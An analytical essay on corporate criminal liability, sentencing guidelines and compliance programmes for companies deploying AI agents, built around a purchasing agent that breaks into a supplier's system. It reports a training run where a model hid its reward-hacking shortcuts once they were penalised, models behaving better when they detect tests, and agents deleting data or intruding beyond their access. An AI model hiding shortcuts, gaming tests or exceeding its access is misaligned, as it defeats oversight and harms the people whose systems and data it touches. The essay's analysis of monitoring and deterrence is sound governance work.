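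The law professor John Coffee pointed out that a fine cannot take more than a company has. If a company worth $25 million has a 25% chance of being caught, it expects to lose at most $6.25 million for an offence that does $10 million of harm. The authorities would have to detect 40% of such offences for the expected fine to match the harm. Many convicted organisations cannot pay even the minimum fine, as the U.S. Sentencing Commission (2009) noted. Once a fine reaches the most a company can pay, only a higher chance of detection can strengthen the threat. The company can often raise that chance more cheaply than the police can, since it holds the records and employs the witnesses.

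### Why policing can cost a company money

A large fine may give a company a reason not to look for offences. Arlen (1994) identified this problem in *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*. It arises because respondeat superior makes a company liable however hard it tried to catch the offender.

The company that commits four offences and expects to pay $40 million in fines is considering a programme that checks purchases, follows up complaints and passes the results to the authorities. The programme would deter one of the four offences, but it would double the chance of detection for the other three, to 50%. The company would then expect to be fined for one and a half offences instead of one, which comes to $60 million. The public would suffer $10 million less harm, but the company would be $20 million worse off before it had paid for the programme. A bigger fine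 would increase that loss, to $40 million if the fine were $80 million per offence.

Arlen and Kraakman distinguish preventive measures, which make an offence harder or less profitable, from policing measures, which make the authorities more likely to find out about it. A flat fine gives companies a good reason to invest in prevention, because they cannot be fined for an offence they prevented. But it can discourage policing. The manufacturer would happily block its purchasing agent from reaching outside systems, but it would be less keen to keep a full record of the agent's actions, read it, and report what it found.

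### A discount for companies that police themselves

Arlen and Kraakman propose a high standard fine and a lower one for companies that monitor their staff, investigate suspicions and report offences. The lower fine still equals the harm divided by the chance of detection, but the company's own policing has raised that chance. In the example it falls to $20 million:

| | Offences | Chance of detection | Fine per detected offence | Company expects to pay | Harm to others |
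|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No programme | 4 | 25% | $40 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| Programme, same fine | 3 | 50% | $40 million | $60 million | $30 million |
| Programme, lower fine | 3 | 50% | $20 million | $30 million | $30 million |

With the lower fine, the company saves $10 million by adopting the programme, so it will adopt any programme that costs less than that. The saving equals the harm the programme prevents. If a company reported every offence, detection would be certain and the fine would be $10 million.

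Arlen and Kraakman object to letting a company with a good programme off altogether, because it would then ignore the $30 million of harm that its business still causes. It would price its products too low and make too many of them. This matters more for AI agents than for employees, because a deployer can start a thousand more agents without hiring anyone, and a small risk from each can add up to a large one. The British failure-to-prevent offences have the same weakness, since reasonable procedures are a complete defence, although the victims may still be able to sue. Arlen opposes a compliance defence in the United States, according to Corporate Crime Reporter's *NYU Law Professor Jennifer Arlen on Corporate Crime and Prosecutorial Discretion*.

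Arlen and Kraakman also consider and reject paying companies to police themselves. Every company would qualify for a payment whether or not anything had gone wrong, and some might encourage an offence to collect a reward for reporting it. A deployer could encourage an offence with a one-line instruction to its agent.

They give two more reasons to penalise companies, which apply less well to AI agents. A company can often discipline its staff more cheaply than the state can, and the threat of a fine convinces staff that the company will do so. Threatening an agent achieves little, so the company would have to discipline the people who choose the agent's instructions and access.

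All this assumes that managers try to maximise the company's profits. In a large public company, managers do much of the policing and do not directly pay the fine. Arlen and Kraakman think this makes every kind of corporate fine less effective, and may call for penalties or rewards aimed at managers themselves.

### The US Sentencing Guidelines

Federal courts calculate a company's fine in two steps, set out in the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Guidelines Manual* (2025). They first set a base fine, which is the largest of three amounts: the company's gain, the victims' loss, and a figure from a table that rises with the seriousness of the offence. The loss counts only to the extent that someone caused it intentionally, knowingly or recklessly. If prosecutors prove that an employee was reckless about the supplier's $20 million loss, for example by giving the purchasing agent wide access after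 a warning, the base fine is at least $20 million.

The second step is the culpability score. Every company starts with five points. An effective compliance programme takes off three. Prompt self-reporting takes off five, if the company also cooperates fully and accepts responsibility. The score determines a minimum and maximum multiplier for the base fine. For the manufacturer, with a base fine of $20 million, the results are:

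| What the manufacturer did | Score | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| No effective programme, no report | 5 | $20–40 million |
| Effective programme, no credit for reporting | 2 | $8–16 million |
| Reported itself, cooperated and accepted responsibility | 0 | $1–4 million |

A score below zero doesn't reduce the fine any further, so the manufacturer gains nothing more from the programme credit if it reports itself. The programme may still have been useful, because it could be how the manufacturer discovered the intrusion in time to report it.

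Arlen and Kraakman apply Becker's rule to everything a company has to pay, including civil damages. At a 25% chance of detection, $20 million of harm calls for a total of $80 million. The fines alone look low by that standard, but the manufacturer may also have to compensate the supplier. If it does so in full, it pays $40–60 million without any credit, which is the right total if the chance of detection is between a third and a half. If it also reports itself, it pays $21–24 million, slightly more than the harm, which is about right when detection is certain.

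The discount may still be too small to make reporting worthwhile. Suppose the manufacturer's engineers find the intrusion the next day, and the supplier knows that its system crashed but not why. If the manufacturer reports itself, it pays $21–24 million for certain. If it keeps quiet and the chance of discovery is 25%, it expects to pay $10–15 million. At the midpoints of these ranges, reporting is cheaper only if the chance of discovery is above 45%. Prosecutors can improve the offer by declining to charge, but the manufacturer would still owe the supplier $20 million, so silence would be cheaper if the chance of discovery were below 40%.

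These figures leave out some of the risks of not reporting. An engineer may go to the authorities, and a company that delays its report unreasonably loses the programme credit as well. But a company that investigators catch can still earn two points by cooperating and accepting responsibility. Arlen and Kraakman concluded in 1997 that the guidelines gave companies too little incentive to monitor, investigate and report, and the structure of the score has not changed much since.

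The score rises if senior people took part in an offence, condoned it or were wilfully ignorant of it. In a company with at least 5,000 employees, such conduct by someone in top management adds five points. If the head of purchasing was in top management and switched off the alerts to avoid learning more, the manufacturer's score would be 10 and its fine $40–80 million. The company would also lose the programme credit, unless its compliance staff reported directly to the board, had no part in the offence and found it before outsiders were likely to, and the company reported it promptly.

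If the manufacturer had 40 employees and ran the same agent, her conduct would add only one point, and the fine would be $24–48 million. The Commission adds more points for larger organisations because their managers hold a greater trust and because tolerance of crime is more dangerous where more people might commit it. Counting employees was a reasonable way to measure that danger in 1991, but it makes less sense for a company where 40 people supervise several thousand agents.

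The recklessness requirement could matter even more, because if the manufacturer's staff were merely careless, the court ignores the supplier's loss and uses the larger of the manufacturer's gain and the amount in the table. The gain might be a few hundred thousand dollars saved on parts. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Inflationary Adjustment* (2026) updates the table for inflation, effective 1 November 2026 (U.S. Sentencing Commission, *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines*, 2026). Resch's *U.S. Sentencing Commission* (2026) lists the subjects of that year's seven amendments, and the culpability score is not among them.

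Probably few sentenced companies earn the programme credit. It is hard to persuade a judge that a programme was effective when it failed to stop the crime. The companies with the best programmes may also never reach a judge, since some prosecutors were already declining to charge them in the 1990s. And courts do not always calculate the score. A U.S. Sentencing Commission table covering October 2004 to early January 2005 shows that courts applied the fine guidelines in 22 of 45 cases. Some of the other organisations could not pay, and some files lacked the data. The sample is small and old, but it suggests that a company should not expect the guidelines to determine its fine. A good programme probably helps a company more before it is charged than after it is convicted.

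### Google's training penalty

Google found a similar problem while training an AI model. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run meant to penalise shortcuts, which are ways of getting a high score without doing the task properly. By accident, the penalty also applied to the model's written reasoning, the notes it produces while working towards an answer.

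*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Over the course of training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the total number of shortcuts also rose by 26%, the model was taking about four times as many unmentioned shortcuts by the end. In a comparable run where the scoring could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. The penalty therefore probably caused the drop in mentions, though this was a single small run and Google did not use it for any production model.

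In both cases, a penalty reduces disclosure more than it reduces misconduct. But the company in Arlen's example calculates that policing will cost it $20 million and decides against it. Google's figures do not show that the model made a decision, and a training penalty can have this effect without one.

The penalty in Google's run also applied to the disclosure itself, as if a company disciplined employees for writing "this may be illegal" in emails and then found fewer such emails but worse conduct. A fine for hacking, by contrast, punishes the hacking and discourages disclosure only because disclosure leads to the fine. The remedies therefore differ. Arlen and Kraakman would keep the fine but reduce it for companies that disclose, while Google's policy is not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

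The comparison supports a fairly narrow rule that courts and regulators should avoid treating an incriminating passage in an agent's notes as an offence in itself. If they did, deployers would prefer agents that do not write such passages, and developers would have a reason to train them that way.

### The case for abolishing corporate criminal liability

Arlen and Kraakman's arithmetic works for any penalty, and they leave open whether it should be criminal or civil. In *The Forlorn Hope*, Hasnas (2022) argues that it should never be criminal, because criminal punishment is only for people who deserve it. Shareholders pay a company's fine, unless the company passes the cost on to customers through higher prices or to employees through lower pay and lost jobs. Most of these people knew nothing about the offence and could not have stopped it. Hasnas compares this to punishing parents for their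 teenagers' crimes, which would undoubtedly deter a lot of teenage crime but which he thinks a liberal legal system should not do.

A common answer is that ordinary punishment hurts innocent people too, such as a prisoner's children. Hasnas replies that a court would spare the children if it could, but that a court fining a company deliberately penalizes people who did nothing wrong, even though prosecutors could have charged the guilty employees.

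Hasnas also thinks that corporate prosecutions make companies worse at preventing crime. Companies fear indictment more than the fine. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen had $9 billion in revenue and more than 28,000 employees, but its clients left after prosecutors indicted it. By Hasnas's account, about 200 people remained when it was convicted, to process the claims against it. The fine was $500,000. The Supreme Court later overturned the conviction, too late to save the firm. To avoid indictment, companies monitor their employees and turn in the guilty ones, as prosecutors want. Hasnas argues that this breeds distrust, and that companies would prevent more crime by treating staff fairly and giving them reasons to behave well.

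Smith (2022), in *Corporate Criminal Liability*, reaches the same conclusion by looking at how the law treats other organisations. American prosecutors charge police officers who violate people's rights but do not charge their departments, even though a department has a chain of command and money to pay a fine. When organised crime controlled some labour unions, prosecutors went after corrupt officials and the government used civil lawsuits to reform the unions. Smith would treat companies the same way, with stronger civil regulation and more prosecutions of individuals.

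In *Countering Capture*, Arlen (2022) accepts that civil penalties can be as large as criminal ones, but argues that companies facing only civil liability could use their political influence to weaken enforcement. Corporate Crime Reporter's *Jennifer Arlen on the Battle for Our Souls and Deterring Corporate Crime* quotes her citing pressure in the House of Representatives to reduce enforcement against companies, and resistance to the tax and securities regulators. Under Becker's rule, a company that causes $10 million of harm and has a 25% chance of being caught should face a $40 million penalty. If lobbying cuts the regulator's staff and that chance falls to 10%, the company expects to pay only $4 million, even though the penalty in the statute is unchanged.

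This answers Smith better than it answers Hasnas, who objects to punishing innocent people however well it works. But Hasnas accepts that a company can owe damages for what its employees did, because damages are not punishment. Since shareholders lose money either way, the moral disagreement is mainly about whether the state may condemn the company, and risk destroying it, for something most of its people did not do.

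AI agents weaken the case for abolition in one respect. Hasnas and Smith both expect prosecutors to charge the guilty employees, but when an agent breaks into a supplier's system overnight, there may be no guilty employee to charge. That would leave only the civil claim. Hasnas could fairly reply that if nobody at the manufacturer is guilty, the case for a criminal fine is even weaker. That is a good reason to require proof that someone at the company was reckless, or at least careless. However, his complaint that surveillance erodes employees' loyalty carries little weight when the company is monitoring software.

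### Logs that the company controls

An AI agent works through software that can record every message, login and payment, whereas a human buyer can agree a crooked deal over lunch and leave no record. A deployer can make its agents' offences much easier or harder to detect by changing a setting, so the chance of detection in Becker's formula becomes partly the company's choice.

This makes the perverse effect stronger. Suppose that complete logs would raise the chance of detection from 25% to 80%. With a flat fine of $40 million per offence, a company whose agents commit four offences expects to pay $128 million in fines if it keeps the logs. If it doesn't, it expects to pay $40 million and saves the cost of storing them. If the fine for a company with complete logs fell to $12.5 million per offence, the company would expect to pay $40 million in fines either way, and each offence it used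 the logs to prevent would reduce its expected fines by $10 million.

If a company keeps no logs and this cuts the chance of detection to 10%, the formula requires a fine of $100 million, which many companies could not pay. So the fine is most likely to reach Coffee's limit when the company has kept the least evidence. For agents that could do serious damage, it would be safer to require logs by law and penalise companies that don't keep them, even when nobody can show that there was an offence.

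Courts see only the offences that come to light, so they cannot measure the chance of detection directly. Arlen and Kraakman also warn that a duty to police is hard to define and expensive to judge. With AI agents, a court can check whether the company kept logs, for how long, and who could alter them, which is easier than establishing whether managers supervised human staff well.

The guidelines do not yet take much advantage of this. To earn credit for cooperating, a company should disclose all the relevant information it knows. The main test is whether the information is enough to identify the nature and extent of the offence and the individuals responsible. If the manufacturer kept no logs, investigators might still not know what the agent had done after the company had told them everything it knew. The manual allows full credit when nobody can identify the culprits because employees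 would not cooperate, but that allowance does not mention missing records. Destroying logs to obstruct an investigation adds three points to the score. A company that automatically deletes them after 30 days, before any investigation starts, would probably avoid the increase.

A judge could deal with this by refusing the programme credit to a deployer that cannot reconstruct what its agent did. Even then, a company that controls its logs can hand over the ones that help its case and delete the rest. This would be harder if an independent party kept a copy. The copy should cover the agent's actions as well as its written reasoning, so that the login to the supplier's system is on record even if the agent never mentioned it.

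## Judging a compliance programme that covers AI agents

Prosecutors consider a company's compliance programme when deciding whether to charge the company, and judges consider the programme again when setting the fine. By then it has failed at least once, so both must decide how much credit it still deserves. Judges seldom give any credit. US federal courts sentenced 110 organisations in fiscal 2025, according to the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations*. The courts used the culpability score for 36 of them and found an effective programme at one. These figures are weak evidence about corporate programmes in general, because they leave out companies that avoided conviction, and two-thirds of the 110 organisations had fewer than 50 employees.

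### The elements of an effective programme

Judges take their standard from the Sentencing Guidelines. The Commission issued its first rules for organisations in 1991. It gave compliance programmes a section of their own in 2004, after Congress told it to make sure that the rules were strong enough to deter corporate crime. Under the U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentencing of Organizations* (2025), a company must exercise due diligence to prevent and detect crime, and must promote a culture that encourages people to obey the law. Missing the offence in question does not necessarily make the programme ineffective. At a minimum, the company must:

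1. set standards and procedures to prevent and detect crime;
2. have a board that understands and oversees the programme, a senior person with overall responsibility for it, and someone who runs it day to day with adequate resources and direct access to the board;
3. make reasonable efforts to keep people with a history of illegal conduct out of positions of substantial authority;
4. train its directors, its employees and, where appropriate, its outside agents;
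5. monitor and audit for crime, evaluate the programme periodically, and give people a way to report suspicions without fear of retaliation;
6. reward compliance, and discipline people who commit offences or fail to take reasonable steps against them;
7. respond to any offence it finds, and change the programme so that the offence does not happen again.

The company must also periodically assess which crimes its business is likely to produce and adjust each element of its compliance programme to address them. For example, the Commission says a company whose sales staff can set prices needs procedures against price-fixing. By the same reasoning, a manufacturer that lets software negotiate with suppliers should consider what the software might do to find out a supplier's lowest price.

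Some of these elements cover only human beings. The manual defines an agent as "any individual" authorised to act for the organisation. It also defines people with substantial authority as "individuals", and one of its examples is somebody who can negotiate or set price levels. The purchasing agent does this job, but software is not an individual. Read literally, the manual does not require the manufacturer to check the agent's history or train it. The manufacturer could also avoid the increase in its culpability score for the involvement of people with authority, an increase that 24 of the 36 organisations received in 2025. A judge who wanted to examine how the manufacturer supervised the agent would have to rely on the broader duties to set procedures, monitor and assess risk.

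The manual's definition of wilful ignorance is wider than the criminal law's definition of wilful blindness. It covers anyone who knew of circumstances that would lead a reasonable person to investigate but did not do so. If the head of purchasing saw the alerts about her agent but did not look into them because she was busy, she might fit that definition without being guilty of a crime. Her wilful ignorance would matter only if prosecutors could convict the manufacturer some other way.

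The manual lets small organisations be less formal, for example by training people at staff meetings and monitoring them through regular "walk-arounds". Walk-arounds make sense in a small workshop, but they won't show a manager what several thousand AI agents are doing. A court can still demand more, because a company's failure to follow applicable industry practice or government standards counts against its programme. Once most companies test and log their agents in a particular way, a small company that doesn't will find it harder to argue that its programme is effective.

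### The three questions prosecutors ask

Prosecutors use the Department of Justice's *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs* (2024) to judge whether a programme is well designed, has the resources and authority to function, and works in practice. They assess the programme as it stood at the time of the offence and at the time of the charging decision, so a company can earn some credit for fixing problems in between. The department provides many sample questions but warns that they are neither a checklist nor a formula.

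A well-designed programme starts from the risks of the particular business and directs most of its effort at the largest ones. It also covers outside suppliers, including the developers from whom many deployers buy their agents. Prosecutors ask whether the company monitored a supplier throughout the relationship, and whether it had and used a right to audit the supplier. For an AI agent, the contract should at least require the developer to give notice before changing the underlying model. Otherwise, a deployer that tested the agent only in January may be relying on a test of a model the developer replaced in March.

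Prosecutors look at a compliance programme's resources to tell whether it works or is only a "paper program". They ask whether compliance staff can access the data they need, whether they report to the board, and whether the company ever stopped or changed a deal because of their concerns. They also ask whether the company spends much more on technology for finding business than on technology for detecting risks. A manufacturer that pays $2 million a year for AI purchasing agents and has one analyst checking their work in a spreadsheet would struggle to give a good answer.

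To judge whether the programme worked in practice, prosecutors look at how the offence came to light and whether the company missed earlier warnings. They also expect an honest analysis of the root cause. A company that blames an AI malfunction would also need to ask who gave the agent its access and why nobody noticed the first attempt.

The Justice Department added questions about AI to its compliance guidance in September 2024. Nicole Argentieri, who then headed its Criminal Division, said that prosecutors would consider whether a company was vulnerable to schemes that used new technology. Bloomberg Law's *DOJ Gives Prosecutors AI Risk Assessment Rules for Company Talks* reports her example of false approvals and documents generated by AI. The guidance asks how the company limits unintended consequences, what it does about deliberate misuse by insiders, and whether its controls keep the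 technology to its intended purposes. It also asks what "baseline of human decision-making" the company uses to assess AI, and how quickly the company can detect and correct an AI decision that conflicts with its values.

Argentieri's example concerns a person who uses AI to commit a crime. The manufacturer would do well on the questions written for that case, because no insider misused the purchasing agent and it was doing what the manufacturer bought it for. The questions about unintended consequences and speed of correction fit much better. It also helps to compare the agent with the human baseline. If the manufacturer's human buyers had negotiated for twenty years without breaking into anyone's computer, an agent that breaks into one in its first year has, even if it saves money on parts, made the company less law-abiding.

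*AI and Corporate Compliance* (2026), by the Haynes Boone lawyers Blikshteyn, Newman and Issar, says the 2024 questions made clear that the department saw AI as raising novel compliance challenges. Nine months after the paper, the department played down the novelty.

### The memorandum of December 2026

The nine-page memorandum of 3 December 2026 tells prosecutors to treat AI like any other product, under obligations that long predate it. Smalley reports that, according to its cover page, the memorandum creates no new legal obligations and does not require any particular technology, testing method, record-keeping procedure or compliance structure. The department also says it will not become a "general regulator" of AI, though it may add to the guidance as the technology changes.

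The department prepared the memorandum with its Super Intelligence Task Force, which Attorney General Todd Blanche created in October to coordinate criminal and civil enforcement. According to the law firm Sidley's *DOJ Establishes Super Intelligence Task Force to Coordinate AI-Related Enforcement*, Blanche directed it to deal with misuse of AI by foreign states, transnational criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud. The purchasing agent's intrusion does not obviously fit any of these categories. But the guidance on compliance programmes applies to any company that uses AI, so prosecutors could still use it to judge the manufacturer.

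Under the memorandum, a company should be ready to explain what its AI is authorised to do, what tools it uses to track and reduce risks, and how management learns of incidents and responds. Stephen Weiss, who co-chairs the task force, was more specific about agents in the Department of Justice's announcement, where he said he wants companies to "scope agent authority, monitor impact in real time, and welcome independent testing".

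A company scopes an agent's authority by writing down what the agent may do and setting its access to match. The manufacturer might let its agent read suppliers' catalogues, send messages and place orders of up to $50,000. The agent would need a person's approval to log in to any computer system the manufacturer does not own. It then could not have entered the supplier's system without approval unless it found a way round that control.

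Neither technical permissions nor an instruction to follow the law is enough by itself to show that a programme is effective. Agents can fail to follow instructions. Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance* describes an agent that deleted a company's live data although its instructions told it not to guess or run destructive commands. Permissions are more reliable, but they are often wider than the task requires. PocketOS's coding agent stayed within its access when it deleted the company's database. A company that never checks how an agent uses its permissions has no evidence that they are the right ones.

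The manufacturer's agent acted at night, so a morning review of its activity would have found the intrusion only after the supplier's ordering system had failed. Real-time monitoring can catch an intrusion sooner, but it helps only if an alert reaches someone who is awake or the software can suspend the agent by itself. For most companies, automatic suspension will be cheaper than a night shift.

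Weiss asks companies to "welcome" independent testing, though the cover page says that no particular test is compulsory. An independent test is still likely to persuade prosecutors more than an internal one, because the people who built or bought the agent have a reason to choose tests it will pass.

Prosecutors will also consider how well a company's leaders appear to understand the risks of AI and whether they have addressed those risks with suitable controls. This works against one of the bad incentives in respondeat superior, which is to keep managers ignorant. A manager who knows nothing about the agents is unlikely to make the company guilty through her knowledge, but under the memorandum her ignorance weakens the company's case for leniency.

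A programme can earn credit even if it fails to prevent misconduct, provided it is based on risk and gives AI appropriate attention and resources. The department has extended this policy to AI from its 2024 guidance, which already allowed credit for programmes that concentrate on high-risk transactions. Detection also counts in the company's favour if it leads to prompt repairs and self-reporting. If the manufacturer's engineers found the intrusion the next day, and the manufacturer stopped the agent and reported the intrusion, that would help show that the programme was working.

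The memorandum, though, gives companies a reason to prepare only for cases in which an employee is also at fault. Unplanned behaviour alone does not make a company liable, and prosecutors will look for wilful participation or wilful blindness. If nobody at the manufacturer had a guilty mind, it would not matter to prosecutors whether the manufacturer had an excellent programme or none. Most companies would still be unwise to rely on this gap, because they cannot know in advance which kind of case they will face, and a victim's lawyers will look for carelessness in either kind.

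Record-keeping is also a weak point. A company that deletes its logs every 30 days breaks no rule in the memorandum, but it may struggle to convince prosecutors that it knew what its agents were doing.

Andrew Weissmann, a former federal prosecutor, wrote the next day that the department was plainly not applying the guidance to Nvidia. By his account, the chipmaker has never had a chief compliance officer, yet Blanche called it a good corporate citizen without any completed investigation. Weissmann sees favouritism, and his criticism of Blanche's remark may be fair, but the guidance covers how prosecutors should judge a programme in a case they are investigating, not which companies to investigate. A company can therefore ignore it for years without hearing from a prosecutor.

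Banks have less freedom, because examiners can inspect them without suspecting a crime. Jaeger (2026) reports in *OCC gives examiners a six-pillar playbook for bank super intelligence use* that in November 2026 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued a framework to help examiners evaluate banks' use of AI, including agents. If the manufacturer had been a bank, an examiner might have asked about the purchasing agent's access before the intrusion.

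### The White House Accord

The memorandum also cites the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a two-page document that President Trump signed on 29 September 2026 with executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models, the most capable ones:

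- Internal controls monitor what the models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release. They should also keep models from hacking into systems.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes the problems it finds.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls as well.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that repairs happen.

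The language on hacking followed that summer's intrusions, of which Anthropic alone had by then reported four.

The Accord is voluntary and has no penalties. A signatory that skipped its outside audit would lose nothing under it except some of its reputation. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves. Arlen and Kraakman also want companies to police themselves, but their scheme relies on a high fine for those that don't.

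The Accord could still matter indirectly. If a court convicted one of the six companies of a crime, prosecutors could argue that the four layers had become industry practice and that a company without them lacked an effective programme. Customers or state officials might also sue a company that advertised audits it never carried out. The signatories expect to meet regularly to agree on standards, and the Accord states that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense.

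The manufacturer does not train frontier models, so none of this directly binds it, but it could copy the structure on a small scale. Its engineers could run the controls, someone outside the purchasing department could check them, an outside firm could test the agent once a year, and a named director could read the results.

### From employees to agents

Most elements of a programme have an equivalent for AI agents, although the work often falls to different people:

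| Element | For an employee | For an AI agent | Which is easier? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiring checks | Take up references and check for past offences | Test the agent on simulated work that includes chances to cheat, ask the developer about known incidents, and retest after every update | The agent, if it behaves the same way in tests |
| Training | Give courses and case studies, then test the employee | Write instructions, add examples or retrain the model, then check that its behaviour has changed | The agent in familiar situations, perhaps the employee in new ones |
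| Limits on authority | Set spending limits and approval rules | Block logins, payments and commands that the task does not need | The agent |
| Supervision | Watch some of the work and audit a sample | Log every action, raise alerts automatically, and let a named person stop all copies | The agent, if somebody reads the logs |
| Discipline | Warn, cut pay or dismiss | Restrict, retrain or withdraw the agent, and discipline the people who set it up badly | The employee |
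| Reporting | Offer a confidential hotline | Have the agent refer doubtful cases to compliance staff, and encourage employees to report what agents do | The employee |

The biggest advantage is that agents can be tested before use. No employer can give a job applicant 3,000 chances to break into a supplier's computer, but a deployer can do this with an agent in a simulation. If the agent never breaks in, the deployer can be 95% confident that its true rate of intrusion under those conditions is below about 1 in 1,000 (three divided by the number of trials). A company whose agents conduct 10,000 negotiations a year, each with a similar temptation, could still expect up to about ten intrusions a year.

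The calculation also assumes that the agent behaves in real work as it did in the test. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that its engineers had designed to recognise an emissions test and cut pollution only during the test. A language model can sometimes notice signs of a test, such as invented company names or an unrealistically easy opportunity to cheat, and may then behave better, even though nobody designed it to. The deployer can reduce this problem by building its tests from records of real negotiations. It can also compare the agent's logs with its test results and slip occasional test cases into ordinary work. Tests also need a secure environment, since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

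Complete records are another advantage, but only if someone reviews them. If reviewing a negotiation takes 15 minutes, reviewing 10,000 takes 2,500 hours, more than one person can do in a year. Companies will therefore have software read the logs, and that software may be an AI system too. If it runs on the same model as the purchasing agent, it could overlook the same things. A person should read a random sample, including negotiations that the software marked as harmless.

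Identical copies of an agent can all commit the same offence at once, a risk that a human workforce largely avoids. Suppose a website that many suppliers use has a flaw, and each of a company's 100 human buyers has a 1% chance of exploiting it. If they decide independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one will, but almost no chance that ten will. The company will probably catch one culprit and warn the others. If the buyers are instead 100 copies of an agent that all respond in the same way, there is a 99% chance that none exploits the flaw and a 1% chance that all do. The average number of offences is one in both cases, but the company with agents gets no early warning before all 100 copies offend. Real agents would fall somewhere in between, because the same model can respond differently when the details of a task change.

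Prosecutors give a company credit if its compliance programme has prevented or detected misconduct before, so a company might point to a year in which 100 agents did nothing wrong. If the agents are copies, prosecutors should treat that year as weaker evidence than a clean year from 100 people. A company can limit the damage from a shared flaw by introducing each new version gradually. Guidance from American and allied cyber agencies, discussed by Crowell & Moring, recommends starting with low-risk tasks and, until methods of testing agents improve, putting containment and the ability to reverse mistakes ahead of efficiency. One advantage of copies is that a successful repair can reach all of them within minutes.

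Discipline has to apply to the people who set an agent's goals. The department's 2024 guidance includes the question of whether a company has checked that its commercial targets are achievable by lawful means. Suppose the manufacturer's agent must cut purchase prices by 20%, but honest bargaining achieves only 5%. A human buyer could complain that the target is absurd, but the agent may keep trying other methods, so whoever set the target should have to justify it.

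Replacing staff with agents also leaves fewer people to call the hotline. The manufacturer can instruct its agent to refer doubtful cases to the compliance department, and the agent has no job to lose by doing so. But the head of purchasing could remove that instruction in a minute. Referrals will be more reliable if only the compliance department can change the instruction.

### Agents that refuse to break the law

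All of these controls depend on a company that wants to obey the law. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose a safeguard for cases where a company or government doesn't. Developers would build agents that are loyal to the people they work for but refuse to break the law for them. This requirement would apply above all in high-stakes settings such as government, and to the most important laws, including core parts of criminal and constitutional law. O'Keefe and colleagues fear that without it, agents could become "henchmen" who carry out any crime their principal orders.

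To build law into software, O'Keefe and colleagues rely on the ability of language models to read and reason about laws as written. Older proposals involved translating statutes into computer code, which is hopeless for a word like "reasonable". O'Keefe and colleagues also propose that the law place duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving them the rights of a person.

The proposal to make agents follow the law is strongest when the boss is dishonest. A head of purchasing who wants a competitor's secrets has to ask an employee to steal them, and the employee may refuse or call the police. An agent that does whatever she says removes that obstacle. A law-following agent would restore it, which no compliance programme can reliably do if the people in charge of it are involved in the crime.

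The proposal would help less with the manufacturer's honest mistake. The agent would have to recognise that its plan was illegal, which often depends on facts it may not have. If it finds a working password for the supplier's system, it may not know whether the supplier issued the password to the manufacturer or left it exposed by accident. A cautious agent would stop and ask. Some deployers will find that annoying and choose an agent that asks fewer questions, so the proposal probably needs a rule to prevent this. The agent's training may also contain out-of-date law, as it did in Peterson and Nolette's trading firm example.

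A company that tells prosecutors it built its agent to follow the law has shown little more than one that told its agent to do so. To prove its claim, it would need test results and logs. The tests should measure what the agent does as well as what it writes, because Google's accidental penalty led a model to mention its shortcuts less often but not to take fewer of them. Training an agent to obey the law is still useful because no list of blocked actions can cover every crime. But for a known danger, such as logging in to other companies' systems, a block is better because it does not depend on how the agent interprets the law or the facts.

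### A checklist for the purchasing agent

Take the version of the case in which the head of purchasing saw the agent trying to enter another supplier's system and switched off the alerts. Prosecutors could then charge the manufacturer, and would have to judge its programme. Suppose also that the manufacturer gave the agent wide network access, kept full logs that nobody read, and learned of the intrusion from its engineers the next day. It would probably earn little credit for the programme it had at the time, and rather more for a good response. Prosecutors, or a director who wants to ask first, could go through these questions:

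1. Had the company identified the risk? The manufacturer had considered bribes and price-fixing by its buyers, but not intrusions by its agent. That omission is hard to excuse after July 2026, because the department expects companies to learn from other companies' problems.
2. Did anyone define what the agent could do, and did its access match? Its instructions were to get the best price and obey the law, and it could reach almost any system on the internet. This is the manufacturer's worst failure, and would have been the cheapest to avoid.
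3. Did the company test the agent with opportunities to break the law, and test it again after updates? The manufacturer had tested only whether the agent got good prices.
4. Did anyone outside the company or the purchasing department check those tests? Nobody did. Even a short outside test with a supplier's system left unlocked might have revealed the problem.
5. Could a person or a program stop the agent at any hour? The alerts might have done this if they had suspended the agent automatically. They went to the head of purchasing, who could turn them off without telling anyone.
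6. Did the compliance staff have the access and the time to supervise the agent? They had the right to read the logs, but no software to search them and no one assigned to do it.
7. Did senior management and the board know about earlier incidents? The head of purchasing did, and told no one. The board would look better if it had asked for regular reports on the agents and she had lied to it than if it had never asked.
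8. Could the agent meet its targets lawfully? Prosecutors should compare the prices it had to achieve with those that human buyers had obtained.
9. Can the company reconstruct what happened? It can, because it kept the logs. They show the login to the supplier's system, the earlier attempt and the moment when the alerts stopped.
10. What did the company do once it knew? It should have suspended every copy of the agent that day, preserved the logs, told the supplier and reported the offence. Before restarting the agent it should have blocked outside logins, tested the block, and taken control of the alerts away from the purchasing department. If it left the agent running with the same access because the prices were good, prosecutors would have little reason to believe anything else it said about its programme.

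## Whether compliance programmes reduce offending

A company could give good answers to all ten questions and still commit as many offences as before. American law rewards compliance programmes on the assumption that they reduce crime. Researchers have rarely tested that assumption, and their results are mixed.

### Studies of companies

The largest reviews cover what governments do to companies, so they provide only indirect evidence about companies' own programmes. *Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014) pooled studies of laws, inspections, punishments and milder measures such as warning letters, and calculated 25 average effects. Sixteen pointed towards less offending, but only four were statistically significant and none was strong. Punishment by itself had no consistent effect on companies or individuals.

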